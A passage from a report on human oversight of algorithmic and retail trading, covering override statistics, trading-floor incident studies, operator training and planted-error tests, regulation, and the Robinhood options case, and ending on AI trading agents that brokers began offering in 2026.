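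Seven overrides are far too few to show whether overriding helps, and a single one produced $40,000 of the gain. The results vary so much that the true average could be anywhere from a loss of about $20,000 per override to a gain of the same size. If overrides added $4,000 each on average, the desk would need nearly 190 of them to detect the effect with the reliability used earlier for testing strategies. At seven a quarter, that would take more than six years, though pooling several traders' logs would shorten the wait. In the meantime, a manager can learn more from the traders' reasons for overriding than from the resulting profits.

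The "model left alone" column is also an estimate, and it needs a realistic allowance for how much a large order would have moved the price. An override also changes the firm's position, which can change what the model does next. The cleanest solution is to run a second copy of the model that trades only on paper and keeps its own positions. The comparison date also has to stay fixed, or the trader can wait for a day when the override looks good.

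A log of overrides alone can show under-reliance but not over-reliance, because it leaves out the bad orders that the trader let through. The firm should also review a sample of the orders that traders followed, especially losing ones where a warning or news was available at the time. Together, the two records cover every cell of the earlier table.

The model's developers should not be the only judges of the log. In a HedgeNordic article (2023), quantitative analysts admit to the same biases as the portfolio managers they advise, such as looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe. An independent monitor with no stake in the model or the trader's bonus is a better judge.

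### Should people be able to override at all?

RTS 6 already requires that someone be able to stop the system, so the dispute is about whether traders should override one that is working properly. The quantitative trader E. P. Chan, whom Asparouhova and colleagues quote, considers it "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however treacherous the market looks. Much of the evidence supports him. People abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it is better than the alternative, and experts discount advice that would have helped them. The resulting losses stay hidden unless someone calculates what the model would have earned. Letting a trader override the model at any moment also means the strategy is no longer the one that was tested, because the backtest did not include the trader's decisions.

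But no model has all the relevant facts, and the analyst study shows that people hold some of the missing ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) also reports three studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A trader who may trim each order by up to 10% gives up at most about a tenth of a good model's profit on it, instead of losing all of it by abandoning the model.

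The case for overriding is strongest when the trader is reducing risk and can name a specific fact that justifies it. A sensible rule would let traders cancel or shrink an order on grounds the firm has listed in advance, but require a second person's agreement to enlarge or reverse one. Cancelling too often forfeits only the profit the model would have made, whereas a reversed order can keep losing money as the market moves against it.

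Some firms may also want to cap the number of overrides. Financial Analyst Guide, a site for exam candidates, gives the example of a manager who may override a model three times a quarter and must document each reason. A cap makes traders save their overrides for cases they feel sure about, though they may still be wrong. Overrides for broken inputs should not count toward the cap, because a data feed can fail more often than the cap allows.

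## Training operators and testing whether they catch errors

The most detailed record of everyday mistakes on a trading floor comes from a single energy trading firm. Leaver and Reader (2016) analysed 750 incident reports in *Human factors in financial trading*. The firm's staff filed them between January 2013 and January 2015, and they equal about 1% of its trades. A follow-up study covers 1,000 near misses, which are errors caught before they caused a loss. Leaver (2017) describes the follow-up in full in *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, and Reader (2018) summarises the published version in *Near misses in financial trading*.

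### What goes wrong on a trading floor

Staff described each incident in their own words on an online form, anonymously if they wished. The researchers then marked which of six kinds of problem had contributed to it. In the follow-up, they coded each near miss twice, once for what caused the error and once for what caught it. An incident could have several codes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

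| Kind of problem or skill | Causes, 750 incidents | Causes, 1,000 near misses | What caught the near misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slips and lapses, such as typing an extra digit | 61% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Situation awareness: noticing and understanding what is going on | 51% | 13% | 46% |
| Teamwork | 40% | 21% | 65% |
| The software and how people use it | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Leadership | 14% | 11% | 2% |
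| Decision making | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Slips were common but usually harmless, because a colleague or a routine check found them. In the first study, 30% of incidents got past the firm's controls, and these most often involved both poor teamwork and poor situation awareness. About 90% of all incidents involved more than one team. In one example, somebody misread the system and hedged a position that was already flat (neither long nor short), which created a risk.

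Just over half of the cases behind the 65% figure for teamwork have the code "roles and responsibilities", which in the published examples often means that a second person found the error while doing their own job. This supports keeping second checks, but is weaker evidence for communication courses. Software detected only 84 of the 1,000 errors.

Leaver also describes teamwork and situation awareness as skills that work together. Both appear in 208 near misses, but if they were unrelated, they would both appear in about 297 (46% of the 646 teamwork cases). They look more like alternative ways to catch an error than skills used together. Part of the gap arises because every near miss had at least one code, so a case without one skill was more likely to have the other.

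To check the coding, a second person coded half of the 750 incidents and a quarter of the near misses. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For slips in the first study, kappa was 0.72. If both coders found slips in 61% of reports, they would agree on 52% of reports by chance, so a kappa of 0.72 means they agreed on about 87%. Kappa was lower for what caught the near misses, at 0.50 for teamwork and 0.55 for situation awareness.

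Another reason for caution is that poor situation awareness contributed to 51% of incidents in the table's first study but only 13% in the second, although both studies come from the same firm and their periods overlap by a year. The second study left out errors that caused losses, but that cannot explain the whole drop. If all of the first study's failures and 13% of its near misses had involved poor situation awareness, the total would still have been only 39%. The reports, or the way the researchers coded them, must also have changed.

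The data also doesn't show what share of errors the firm caught. In the follow-up, 96% of the selected reports were near misses, but the researchers chose reports partly because they described a near miss. Neither study includes errors that nobody noticed. Staff may also not have reported some errors they did notice, because they feared blame or doubted that reporting would change anything.

The firm booked about 37,500 transactions a year, or roughly 150 each working day, and many of the examples involve people entering or copying trade details. People on a desk that runs algorithms type less and handle many more orders they could misunderstand, so these percentages probably overstate the share of errors that are slips there. Leaver worked at the firm while studying it, which helped her understand the reports, but no outsider has repeated the study elsewhere.

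### From the first lesson to live trading

The data provides little evidence of how much training would help. The researchers coded 32 of the 750 incidents as insufficient training, for instance when somebody could not confidently check the system's output, but they applied this code unreliably. Reader (2015), in *Non-technical skills for managing risk and performance in financial trading*, reviewed 19 field studies of traders and concluded that the industry needed more field research before it could base such training on evidence. The sequence of steps below is reasonable but untested. Only practice with simulated faults has close experimental support, and that comes from process control.

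A trainee should first learn what the algorithm is meant to do. The FCA found that many of the ten trading firms it reviewed in 2025 kept an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behaviour, which would make good training material. The trainee should be able to explain, without looking at a screen, how the pension fund's VWAP algorithm will spread 100,000 shares over the day and what it should do if the exchange halts trading for an hour.

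Then the trainee predicts the screen before seeing it. If the algorithm forecasts that 45% of the day's volume will trade by noon, the trainee writes down 45,000 shares filled, 55,000 open and a position worth about £900,000. The instructor then reveals a screen with 45,000 filled and 50,000 open. The filled figure matches, but the total is 95,000 instead of 100,000, so the trainee has to find out what happened to the other 5,000 shares. Research on learning indirectly supports this step, since people tend to remember an answer better if they have first tried to produce it themselves. But no one has tested whether it makes people better at reading a trading screen.

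Recorded sessions add the pace and clutter of a real trading day. The instructor pauses the recording and asks what the trainee would do next, before revealing how the day ended. Most recordings should come from ordinary days, because a trainee who watches only famous disasters learns to treat every unusual number as the start of one and will raise too many false alarms at work.

There is no good evidence yet that reviewing past incidents reduces new ones. Every month, a specialist gave staff at Leaver's firm a report analyzing four or five recent incidents. The share of trades with a reported incident stayed close to 1% across the two studies. But feedback can encourage people to report more, which could hide a drop in actual incidents.

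Training can then move on to simulated faults. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly, though still not completely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, so the benefit probably comes from experiencing a failure rather than from hours in the simulator. A trading simulator could freeze a price feed, drop some fills from the record or reject one half of a linked pair of orders.

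When trainees start live trading, they should have a position limit of perhaps £20,000 and an experienced operator beside them. The experienced operator has to let the trainee struggle for a while, and the small limit keeps any losses affordable. Firms already test new algorithms with small pilot trades, but nobody seems to have measured whether starting trainees on small trades produces better operators.

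Finally, the firm authorises the trainee for named algorithms rather than for algorithmic trading in general. Someone who can supervise a slow VWAP order may not know what a normal minute looks like for a system that streams currency prices. In the FCA review, many firms' inventories listed who could operate each algorithm, but some did not. An authorisation should also expire after a long absence or a material change to the algorithm, because the system the trainee learned to predict has changed.

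Trading staff can run a firm's error log without psychologists. Leaver and Reader gave 19 trading staff a 90-minute tutorial and asked them to classify 20 incidents. Their agreement with two specialists reached a kappa of 0.87 on the six broad categories. The staff agreed much less with one another on the detailed codes (0.45), so a desk that wants to count its errors should probably use the broad categories.

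### How automation removes the practice its supervisors need

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep their skill by doing the routine work, so an operator who has only watched for years is out of practice. That operator then has to take over when conditions are unusual and therefore harder than average. Because more reliable systems give their operators less practice, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

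She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated process used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. Trading desks are now reaching that stage. A trader who worked large orders by hand in the 1990s knows roughly how many shares a market can absorb in ten minutes, while one who joined last year has always seen an algorithm handle such orders.

Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If traders are similar, they will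 remember how to enter an order but lose their feel for what the position and price ought to be, which they need in order to notice a fault.

Regular manual work is the obvious remedy. A trader could execute one £200,000 order by hand each week. If the fills are 5 basis points worse than the algorithm's, this costs £100 a week, or about £5,000 a year, which is much less than most of the losses in this field. The trader would practise only in ordinary markets, though, since no sensible firm would hand over a large order during a crash for training. Simulators have to cover crashes, and they can include only the faults that somebody has thought of.

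Automating a small task can also remove an unrecognised check for errors. Leaver gives the example of calculating daily profit, where a person who builds the figure from individual trades may notice one that does not belong, but may miss it if given only the total. She raises a similar concern about firms that move their risk staff to a central office away from the traders, because cooperation between the two groups often caught errors. Neither concern is based on a before-and-after comparison. Before automating a task, a firm can search its incident log for errors that people found while doing it.

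### What the law requires

RTS 6 makes training a legal duty. Article 3 requires a firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its algorithms and technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies and the firm's legal obligations. The firm must define the necessary skills, train people who lack them, keep the skills up to date and evaluate them regularly. Staff who submit orders need training in the order systems and in market abuse. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders.

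Article 3 does not prescribe an exam, a number of hours or a pass mark, so a firm could satisfy much of its wording with a slide show and an attendance register. The duty to evaluate skills is harder to meet that way, because attendance does not show whether someone can recognise a runaway order.

Each year the firm must also assess its own compliance. Under Article 9, the risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies it found.

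The US instead licenses certain individuals. Since 2017, FINRA has required people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares, or if they supervise or direct that work from day to day. They have to pass a multiple-choice exam, the Series 57, which mostly covers trading rules. The requirement applies to people who work for FINRA's member brokers, so it normally doesn't cover a developer at a hedge fund that sends its orders through a broker.

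Neither FINRA registration nor the European rule requires anyone to demonstrate that they can catch an error. Registration gives FINRA an identifiable person who knows the rules and whom it can discipline, but no evidence that this person would notice a fault in their own code. The European rule covers more of the people who watch the system but lets each firm decide what counts as competent.

The FCA's 2025 review suggests how UK firms have used this freedom. It found that self-assessments had improved since the previous review in 2018, but that some left out entire elements of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff. The FCA does not say how many. These firms may still have trained their compliance staff, but the senior managers who approved the self-assessments could not tell from the documents whether they had.

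The FCA also found that compliance staff at some firms had too little technical knowledge to challenge traders effectively, while those at other firms questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market. Some firms that bought algorithms did not understand well how the vendor had developed them. These firms would struggle to teach an operator what to expect.

After the review, two of the ten firms had to formally attest that they were making the required improvements. That number comes from the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

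UK law on training does not appear to have changed in substance since then. In October 2025 the FCA moved the main organisational rules for investment firms from legislation into its handbook, and its *PS25/13* (2025) keeps the substance of those rules. CMS's *MiFID Org Reg Moved to FCA and PRA Rulebooks* describes a minor instrument that updated cross-references in the algorithmic trading standards. None of the June and July 2026 changes in the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) concerns algorithmic trading.

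Larger changes may follow, because the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) announced a review of wholesale conduct rules to support growth. It also said the FCA will keep monitoring how firms use algorithms. In November 2026, the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) listed algorithmic trading controls among its latest topics for banks. Jakubowski reports that the failures behind that month's warning included undetected monitoring gaps. A firm that never tests its monitoring can easily have such a gap.

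### Planting errors to test oversight

Planting errors is the direct way to find out whether operators catch them. Airports test their security screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a notice that it was a test after the screener responds or lets the bag through.

A trading firm can plant errors in a simulator or in a replay of an earlier day. Adding them to a live monitoring screen is more realistic but riskier, because an operator may cancel real orders in response to a false fault. The software would have to intercept the cancellation and tell the operator that the fault was a test. The firm also needs a rule for handling a real fault that appears during a test, or somebody will dismiss it as part of the exercise. The firm should tell staff that it runs these tests but not when they will happen.

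Suppose an operator catches all 30 errors that the firm plants. This sounds like proof of reliability, but an operator who misses nearly one error in ten would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, after n errors without a miss, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Errors planted, all caught | Miss rate still plausible |
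|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A desk with a 9.5% miss rate and one real fault a month would miss about one a year. If the operator misses two of 30 test faults, the observed miss rate is 6.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

Few firms could plant 299 errors for each operator. Testing ten operators on 30 errors each would bring the total to 300, but the result would be a team average, and one person who misses a third of their 30 could go unnoticed. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to catch. If all 30 errors involve an extra zero, the test would show almost nothing about whether the operator can spot a frozen price feed.

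Catching an error is useful only if it happens in time, so each planted error needs a deadline. In the earlier example of the pension fund's order, an algorithm was buying £12,000 of unwanted shares every minute. If the firm can tolerate £60,000 of them, the operator has five minutes. The share of all planted errors caught before their deadlines is a better measure than average detection time, which leaves out missed errors. An operator who finds five errors in an average of two minutes and never notices another five still has an average of two minutes.

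It also helps to record the stage at which each error was missed. Suppose 30 planted errors produce 27 alerts. The operator opens 25 of them, recognises 20 as real faults and stops 18 in time. The largest drop, five errors, comes between opening an alert and recognising the fault, so this desk needs better training or a clearer screen, and louder alerts would do little. If the operator relies on alerts alone, training would not help catch the three errors that produced no alert.

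The test also needs good orders, because an operator who flags everything will catch every error. In a test with 30 errors and 300 good orders, most desks would prefer an operator who catches 28 errors and wrongly stops two good orders to one who catches all 30 errors and wrongly stops 150 good orders.

Because most incidents at Leaver's firm crossed from one team to another, some planted errors should too. Drawing on the fines over Citigroup's misread order, Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* similarly recommends that firms test software across the whole flow of a trade, from order capture to booking, rather than one system at a time. A firm could plant a wrong quantity at the start of a trade and see who catches it, if anyone: the trader, the independent monitor or the staff who confirm trades.

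Such a test also shows how much a second person adds. If a trader and a monitor each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both. But if half of each person's misses are errors that their shared screen does not show, both will miss all of those, and about 5.3% of errors will get past both. Giving the monitor a different source of data could then catch more errors than adding a third person to watch the same screen.

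Even a well-designed test probably overstates how well operators catch errors on the job. Operators see several errors in a test session instead of one every few months, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Spreading the errors out makes the test more realistic but slower. At one error a week, a test with 30 errors takes more than half a year, and by then the algorithm may have changed.

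### Responsibility without control

Critics of human oversight argue that a firm or regulator may put a person next to a machine mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. The operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Training can make this worse, because the firm can point to a certificate and say that the operator should have known.

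The objection is a serious one on a trading desk. An operator with 400 alerts a day cannot examine each one, however well trained they are. An operator who needs a manager's approval to pause an algorithm may watch a loss grow while the manager is in a meeting. Both are nominally supervising the system, but someone else decided how many alerts there would be and who could pause an algorithm.

The argument for naming people is that when responsibility is shared, often no one takes it, as when alerts go to a whole group. A named senior manager can also pay for more staff or better software. The UK's senior managers regime holds named executives to account for their areas. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the executive in charge of trading or operations is typically responsible under the regime for overseeing algorithms, and the board is collectively accountable.

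Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a proposal to let firms appoint some of those executives by notifying the regulator instead of seeking its approval first. The change would affect who gets the job, but not whether the operators below them have any real control.

A fair way to divide blame is to ask what the operator could see, how much time they had and what they had the power to do. Firms can partly answer these questions in advance by testing operators with planted errors. If eight out of ten trained operators miss a fault, one who misses it in live trading has done what most competent people would do, and the responsibility lies with whoever left the screen unchanged. An operator has more to explain after missing a fault that nine out of ten catch within a minute. Operators should also be able to record that a workload is unmanageable, or decline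 to authorise an algorithm they do not understand, without losing their jobs.

Heavy blame also discourages staff from reporting errors and makes test results less reliable. The incident log at Leaver's firm let staff report anonymously because traders are generally reluctant to admit errors, and fear of punishment is a well-known cause of under-reporting in hospitals. If missing a test error can lose someone a bonus, operators will warn one another when a test is under way, and the results won't show whether they catch errors unprompted. The firm can avoid much of this by using the first rounds of results only to improve screens and training. Eventually, though, it has to withdraw authorisation from anyone who keeps missing errors that colleagues catch, and it should tell staff about that rule before the first test.

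## Live human support for customers who misread their accounts

Private customers have to interpret their account screens without an operator's training or a colleague watching the same account. When a figure looks wrong, a support agent at the broker may be the only person they can ask.

### What a support agent can do

The agent first confirms which shares and options the customer holds, how much cash is in the account and which orders are open. The agent often then explains a figure, for example that a daily profit compares the price with yesterday's close, not with what the customer paid. If an order is wrong, the agent can try to cancel or correct the part that hasn't traded, but usually can't undo the part that has. If the screen is wrong, the agent has to report the fault to someone who can fix it.

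A customer who complains about an odd balance may have misread it, but if 50 customers complain about the same thing within ten minutes, the software is almost certainly at fault. Support staff can therefore give early warning of software faults, provided the broker counts such complaints and somebody has the job of acting on them.

A bank's execution desk does similar work for professional clients, under easier conditions. If the pension fund's trader sees 30,000 shares filled instead of 12,000 and calls the bank, the person who answers probably knows the order, can see its child orders and can pause the algorithm during the call. A retail agent usually doesn't know the caller and starts with a case number. The agent has to check the caller's identity and work out what they have misunderstood, and may have no access to the trading system. Even professional clients don't always get a good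 answer. During the 2022 crash, Citigroup's execution staff took clients' questions without knowing that the bank's own order had caused it.

### A balance of −$200,000

Options produce some of the most alarming figures. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. If the owner exercises the option, someone who sold the same kind of put has to buy the shares.

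Suppose a customer sells puts on 1,000 shares with a strike of $200 and buys puts on 1,000 shares with a strike of $195. Traders call this a put spread. The owner of the $200 puts exercises them early, so the customer must buy 1,000 shares for $200,000. If the account held no cash, the screen now shows −$200,000.

That cash balance is correct, but it leaves out the shares the customer has just bought and the puts they still own. The table adds both, before premiums (the prices paid and received for the options), and values the $195 puts only at what the customer would gain by exercising them at once.

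| Share price | Cash | Shares | $195 puts | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $210 | −$200,000 | $210,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| $198 | −$200,000 | $198,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| $190 | −$200,000 | $190,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| $150 | −$200,000 | $150,000 | $45,000 | −$5,000 |

However far the shares fall, the customer can sell them for $195,000. The largest possible loss is:

largest loss = (strike sold − strike bought) × shares − premiums received + premiums paid

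If the customer received $4 a share for the first puts and paid $2.50 for the second, the loss is at most $5,000 − $4,000 + $2,500 = $3,500.

An agent who only tells the customer not to worry would leave out that the protection ends when the $195 puts expire. If the shares are at $196 that day, the customer has no reason to exercise them. They would then own $196,000 of shares, bought with the broker's money, and lose $1,000 for every dollar the price drops. A complete answer includes the largest loss, the expiry date and what will happen if the customer does nothing.

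### Where explanation becomes advice

The customer has two main ways to close this position. They can exercise the puts and receive $195,000, or sell both the shares and the puts in the market. If the shares trade at $190 and the puts at $6.50, selling brings in $196,500, which is $1,500 more than exercising.

An agent who describes both choices, with the figures, is explaining the account, but telling the customer which to choose is probably advice. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a particular investment, including whether to exercise an option. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that customer or bases it on their circumstances. US brokers take on extra duties to a private customer when they recommend a trade or a strategy.

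Support staff without a licence may become so cautious about giving advice that they also avoid factual questions. In CBS News' *Former Robinhood workers detail complaints about customer service*, Katy LaPlante, who answered Robinhood's telephone line as a contractor in 2016 and 2017, said that she could not legally give financial advice and that the firm's licensed brokers were often too busy to take her referrals. Five other former support workers told CBS News that brokers were rarely available. When customers asked LaPlante why they couldn't sell a stock, she had to put them off. Explaining why an order failed normally requires facts rather than advice, so she probably lacked information or training as much as a licence.

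### The Robinhood case of 2020

Robinhood is a US broker with a commission-free trading app. In June 2020, Alex Kearns, a 20-year-old student and Robinhood customer, died by suicide after his account showed a cash balance of about −$730,000. The most detailed description of the hours before his death is in his family's complaint, *Kearns v. Robinhood Financial LLC* (2021), which contains allegations, not court findings.

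According to the complaint, the customer had about $16,000 in his account before he opened a put spread. He understood that he could lose less than $10,000 on it. On 11 June, the owner of the puts he had sold exercised them. Robinhood emailed him at 11:01 p.m. to say that it had restricted his account, and again eleven minutes later to say that he had been assigned, which meant he had to buy the shares. He wrote to customer support that night and got an automated reply with a case number. At 3:26 a.m., Robinhood sent another email telling him to deposit $178,612.73 by 17 June.

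At 7:16 a.m. he wrote again, explaining that the puts he had bought should cover the ones he had sold. He received another automated reply. No person answered his third message either. More than a day later, CBS News reports, an automated email suggested that he owed nothing.

The complaint alleges that the puts he still held more than covered the purchase. If so, his explanation was right, and someone who understood options could have confirmed it within minutes. His parents believe a reply would have saved his life, though no one can know whether it would have.

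### What FINRA found

In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood Financial $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. It was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges but consented to the findings.

FINRA found that, at various times since September 2016, the firm had negligently given millions of customers false or misleading information about their cash, their buying power, whether they could trade on margin (with borrowed money), and how much they could lose on certain options trades. More than $7 million of the restitution was for customers who lost money because of such misstatements.

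The negative cash balance Kearns saw was one of the figures FINRA called inaccurate. In the −$200,000 example, by contrast, the cash figure is correct but incomplete. Correcting Kearns's balance would not have been enough, because a negative balance can still look like a debt if the screen doesn't also show what the customer's other options are worth. Kearns had also turned margin "off" and, according to FINRA, could not understand how he had used it to buy securities.

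FINRA also criticised how Robinhood approved customers for options trading. The company relied on software it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by senior staff. The bots often approved customers whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. A stricter approval process might have kept some customers out of trades they didn't understand, whereas better support helps customers who are already in trouble.

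The firm had also failed to report tens of thousands of written complaints to FINRA between 2018 and 2020, mainly because its policy exempted broad categories of them. Some were about false or misleading information. Those complaints could have shown FINRA sooner that many customers were having the same problem.

### How Robinhood changed its display and support

A week after Kearns' death, Robinhood's founders said in *Commitments to Improving our Options Offering* (2020) that they were considering stricter criteria and more education for customers who wanted to trade spreads. That September, Robinhood (2020) said the app would show an account deficit and the steps that could resolve it, and guide customers through an early assignment. Customers could now exercise an option in the app and contact support from the same place.

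These changes address the −$200,000 problem directly, because the customer sees the remedy next to the figure. The profit-and-loss chart that Robinhood (2021) added later, in May 2021, helps less because it shows what a strategy could gain or lose at expiration, and an early assignment happens before then.

Telephone support took longer. Robinhood's *Our Investments in Customer Support* (2021) reported in February that customers could request a call from a registered representative about an open options position. Robinhood also acknowledged that high trading volumes had slowed its replies. That month Sean Casten, the member of Congress for Kearns' home town, called Robinhood's number during a hearing with its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, and reached a recording instead of a person. The recording directed callers to the website or app and then hung up, according to the transcript in Office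 of Rep. Sean Casten's *Casten Grills Robinhood CEO, Vlad Tenev, in Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2021).

Robinhood had about 2,700 support staff by June 2021, more than three times as many as in March 2020, according to its *Meeting Our Responsibilities to Customers* (2021). In October it began offering calls at any hour, for any product, according to *Delivering for Our Customers in 2021* (2021). Its current hours, listed in *How to contact support*, are shorter. The table shows when a customer with an options problem could get a call, and whether those hours included the time of night when Kearns learned of his assignment.

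| Date | Hours for calls about options (Eastern time) | Late on a Thursday night? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | No telephone line | No |
| June 2021 | Monday 5 a.m. to Saturday 5 a.m., day and night | Yes |
| October 2021 | At any time | Yes |
| 2026 | Weekdays, 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | No |

A customer in the same position today could open a chat immediately but would have to wait until morning for a call. That wait may matter more now that Robinhood (2026) has announced AI agents that trade for customers around the clock.

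On Robinhood's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Tenev told investors that AI solved over 75% of support cases, including complex ones that used to need licensed staff. He did not define "solved", so the figure may include customers who gave up as well as those who understood the answer.

### Does support improve understanding?

The experiments closest to this question measured whether people followed advice, not whether they understood it. At the German savings bank, for example, a human adviser made customers follow an AI's advice more closely, but mainly by increasing their emotional trust.

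The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues comes closer, because participants could work out which fund was better with arithmetic. But the chatbot swayed people towards the worse fund at least as strongly as towards the better one. Participants who understood the fees would have rejected the bad recommendation, so most of the effect was probably persuasion.

Support staff have an advantage over those chatbots because an honest agent has no fund to promote and can check the account before answering. A correct explanation of a −$200,000 balance probably helps most people who hear it. It is uncertain how often they understand it and whether a person explains it better than a chatbot.

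### Helpers with something to sell

Some sellers of trading bots include coaching or live support in the price. On 25 January 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a customer warning called *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*, and FINRA issued its own warning about AI and investment fraud the same day. Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024) says the CFTC's warning focused on platforms that claim AI-created algorithms can guarantee huge returns. Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Seeks Public Input on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it also covered cryptocurrency schemes.

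Those warnings are about sales claims, which coaching can make more persuasive. A patient person who answers every question seems trustworthy even if the bot is worthless. If the bot has a losing week, the coach can truthfully say that every strategy has them, and the customer may keep paying. But the coach's answer is no evidence that the bot works, since a strategy with no skill has only slightly more losing weeks than a good one.

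The fee alone can make success unlikely. A customer who has $5,000 in the account and pays $200 a month for the bot and the coach needs a return of 48% a year just to cover the fee. If the seller also earns a commission from a broker for each new deposit or trade, the coach has a reason to recommend a bigger account or a more active setting.

Disclosing the conflict of interest may not be enough, since it did not weaken the chatbot's influence in the fund experiment. Asking someone who earns nothing from the answer is more useful, as is asking the seller for the after-fee results of all its customers, including those who left.

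Regulated brokers have sales interests too. Casten argued at the hearing that Robinhood earned more when customers traded more, and still more when they traded options, because trading firms paid it for their orders. Tenev answered that all those firms paid on the same terms, so payment did not influence where Robinhood sent an order. His answer addresses how Robinhood chose between trading firms, but not its incentive to encourage trading. In 2025, FINRA found that Robinhood had paid influencers to promote it and failed to reasonably supervise their posts, some of which misled investors.

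Criminals also pose as support staff. FINRA's *Be Aware of Support Center Ad Scams* describes search ads that copy a broker's name and logo and lead to a fake website or phone number. The criminals then try to get login details or remote control of the customer's computer. Someone frightened by a negative balance is an easy target, especially if the real broker's number is hard to find. FINRA recommends contacting the broker through its own website or app, or through the number on an account statement, and never giving anyone a password or one-time code.

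### How to measure good support

Brokers should measure waiting time from the customer's first message until someone who can see the account and understands the product gives an answer. An automated case number doesn't count as an answer. Averages can hide the worst waits. If 95 customers out of 100 wait five minutes and the other five wait eight hours, the average is just under 29 minutes. A broker with those waits could truthfully use Robinhood's wording, that it calls back "typically in less than 30 minutes". It should also publish the longest waits, and count separately the customers who face a deadline, such as an option's expiry.

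A broker can measure its support team's accuracy by sending the team test cases with known answers, much as a trading firm plants errors for its operators. In the −$200,000 case, a correct answer includes the largest possible loss, the expiry date and the ways to close the position. The broker needs enough difficult cases, because support can fail all of them and still have an excellent overall score. For example, if a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week and gets all 100 about early assignment wrong but the rest right, it scores 99%.

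A true answer can still leave the customer confused, so the broker should also ask some customers afterwards how much they owe. If they still wrongly believe they owe $200,000, the support has failed. Randomly assigning customers to a person or a chatbot, then asking them this question, would show which explains better. The trial should exclude urgent cases.

Support also has to work when markets fall, because that is when demand for it is highest. Suppose 40 agents each take ten minutes per call, so they can handle 240 calls an hour. On a normal day 200 customers call each hour and few wait long. If a crash raises this to 800, the queue grows by 560 an hour. After three hours 1,680 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven hours. No broker can keep enough spare staff for such a day, but it can train people from other departments to help, and it can answer customers with deadlines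 first. If many customers are asking about the same fault, one clear notice in the app can answer most of them.

Customers can't read a notice in the app if the app has failed. Robinhood's website and app shut down on 2 and 3 March 2020, during extreme market swings. FINRA found that the firm did not use its business continuity plan because the plan covered only events that affected its physical location. Today customers can't ask about their individual accounts on the firm's general telephone line and have to use the app instead. A broker should give customers at least one way to reach a person even when its trading systems fail, and it should test this in the same drills as its kill switch.

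## Supervising an AI agent that trades a personal account

Customers who let an AI agent trade for them have to supervise the agent as well as read the account, and they have no independent monitor to help them. When a strange figure appears on the screen, they may not know what trades preceded it, as they would if they had placed the trades themselves.

### What brokers began offering in 2026

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account (Robinhood, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other companies' software. At first, the agents could trade only shares.

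Connecting an outside agent took some technical skill, so in late September Robinhood announced a version inside its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer named the agent and chose one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts reported that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood itself said only that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible US customers. On the company's 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers could now trade through an agent in the app, but that the feature was still at an early stage (transcript in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026).

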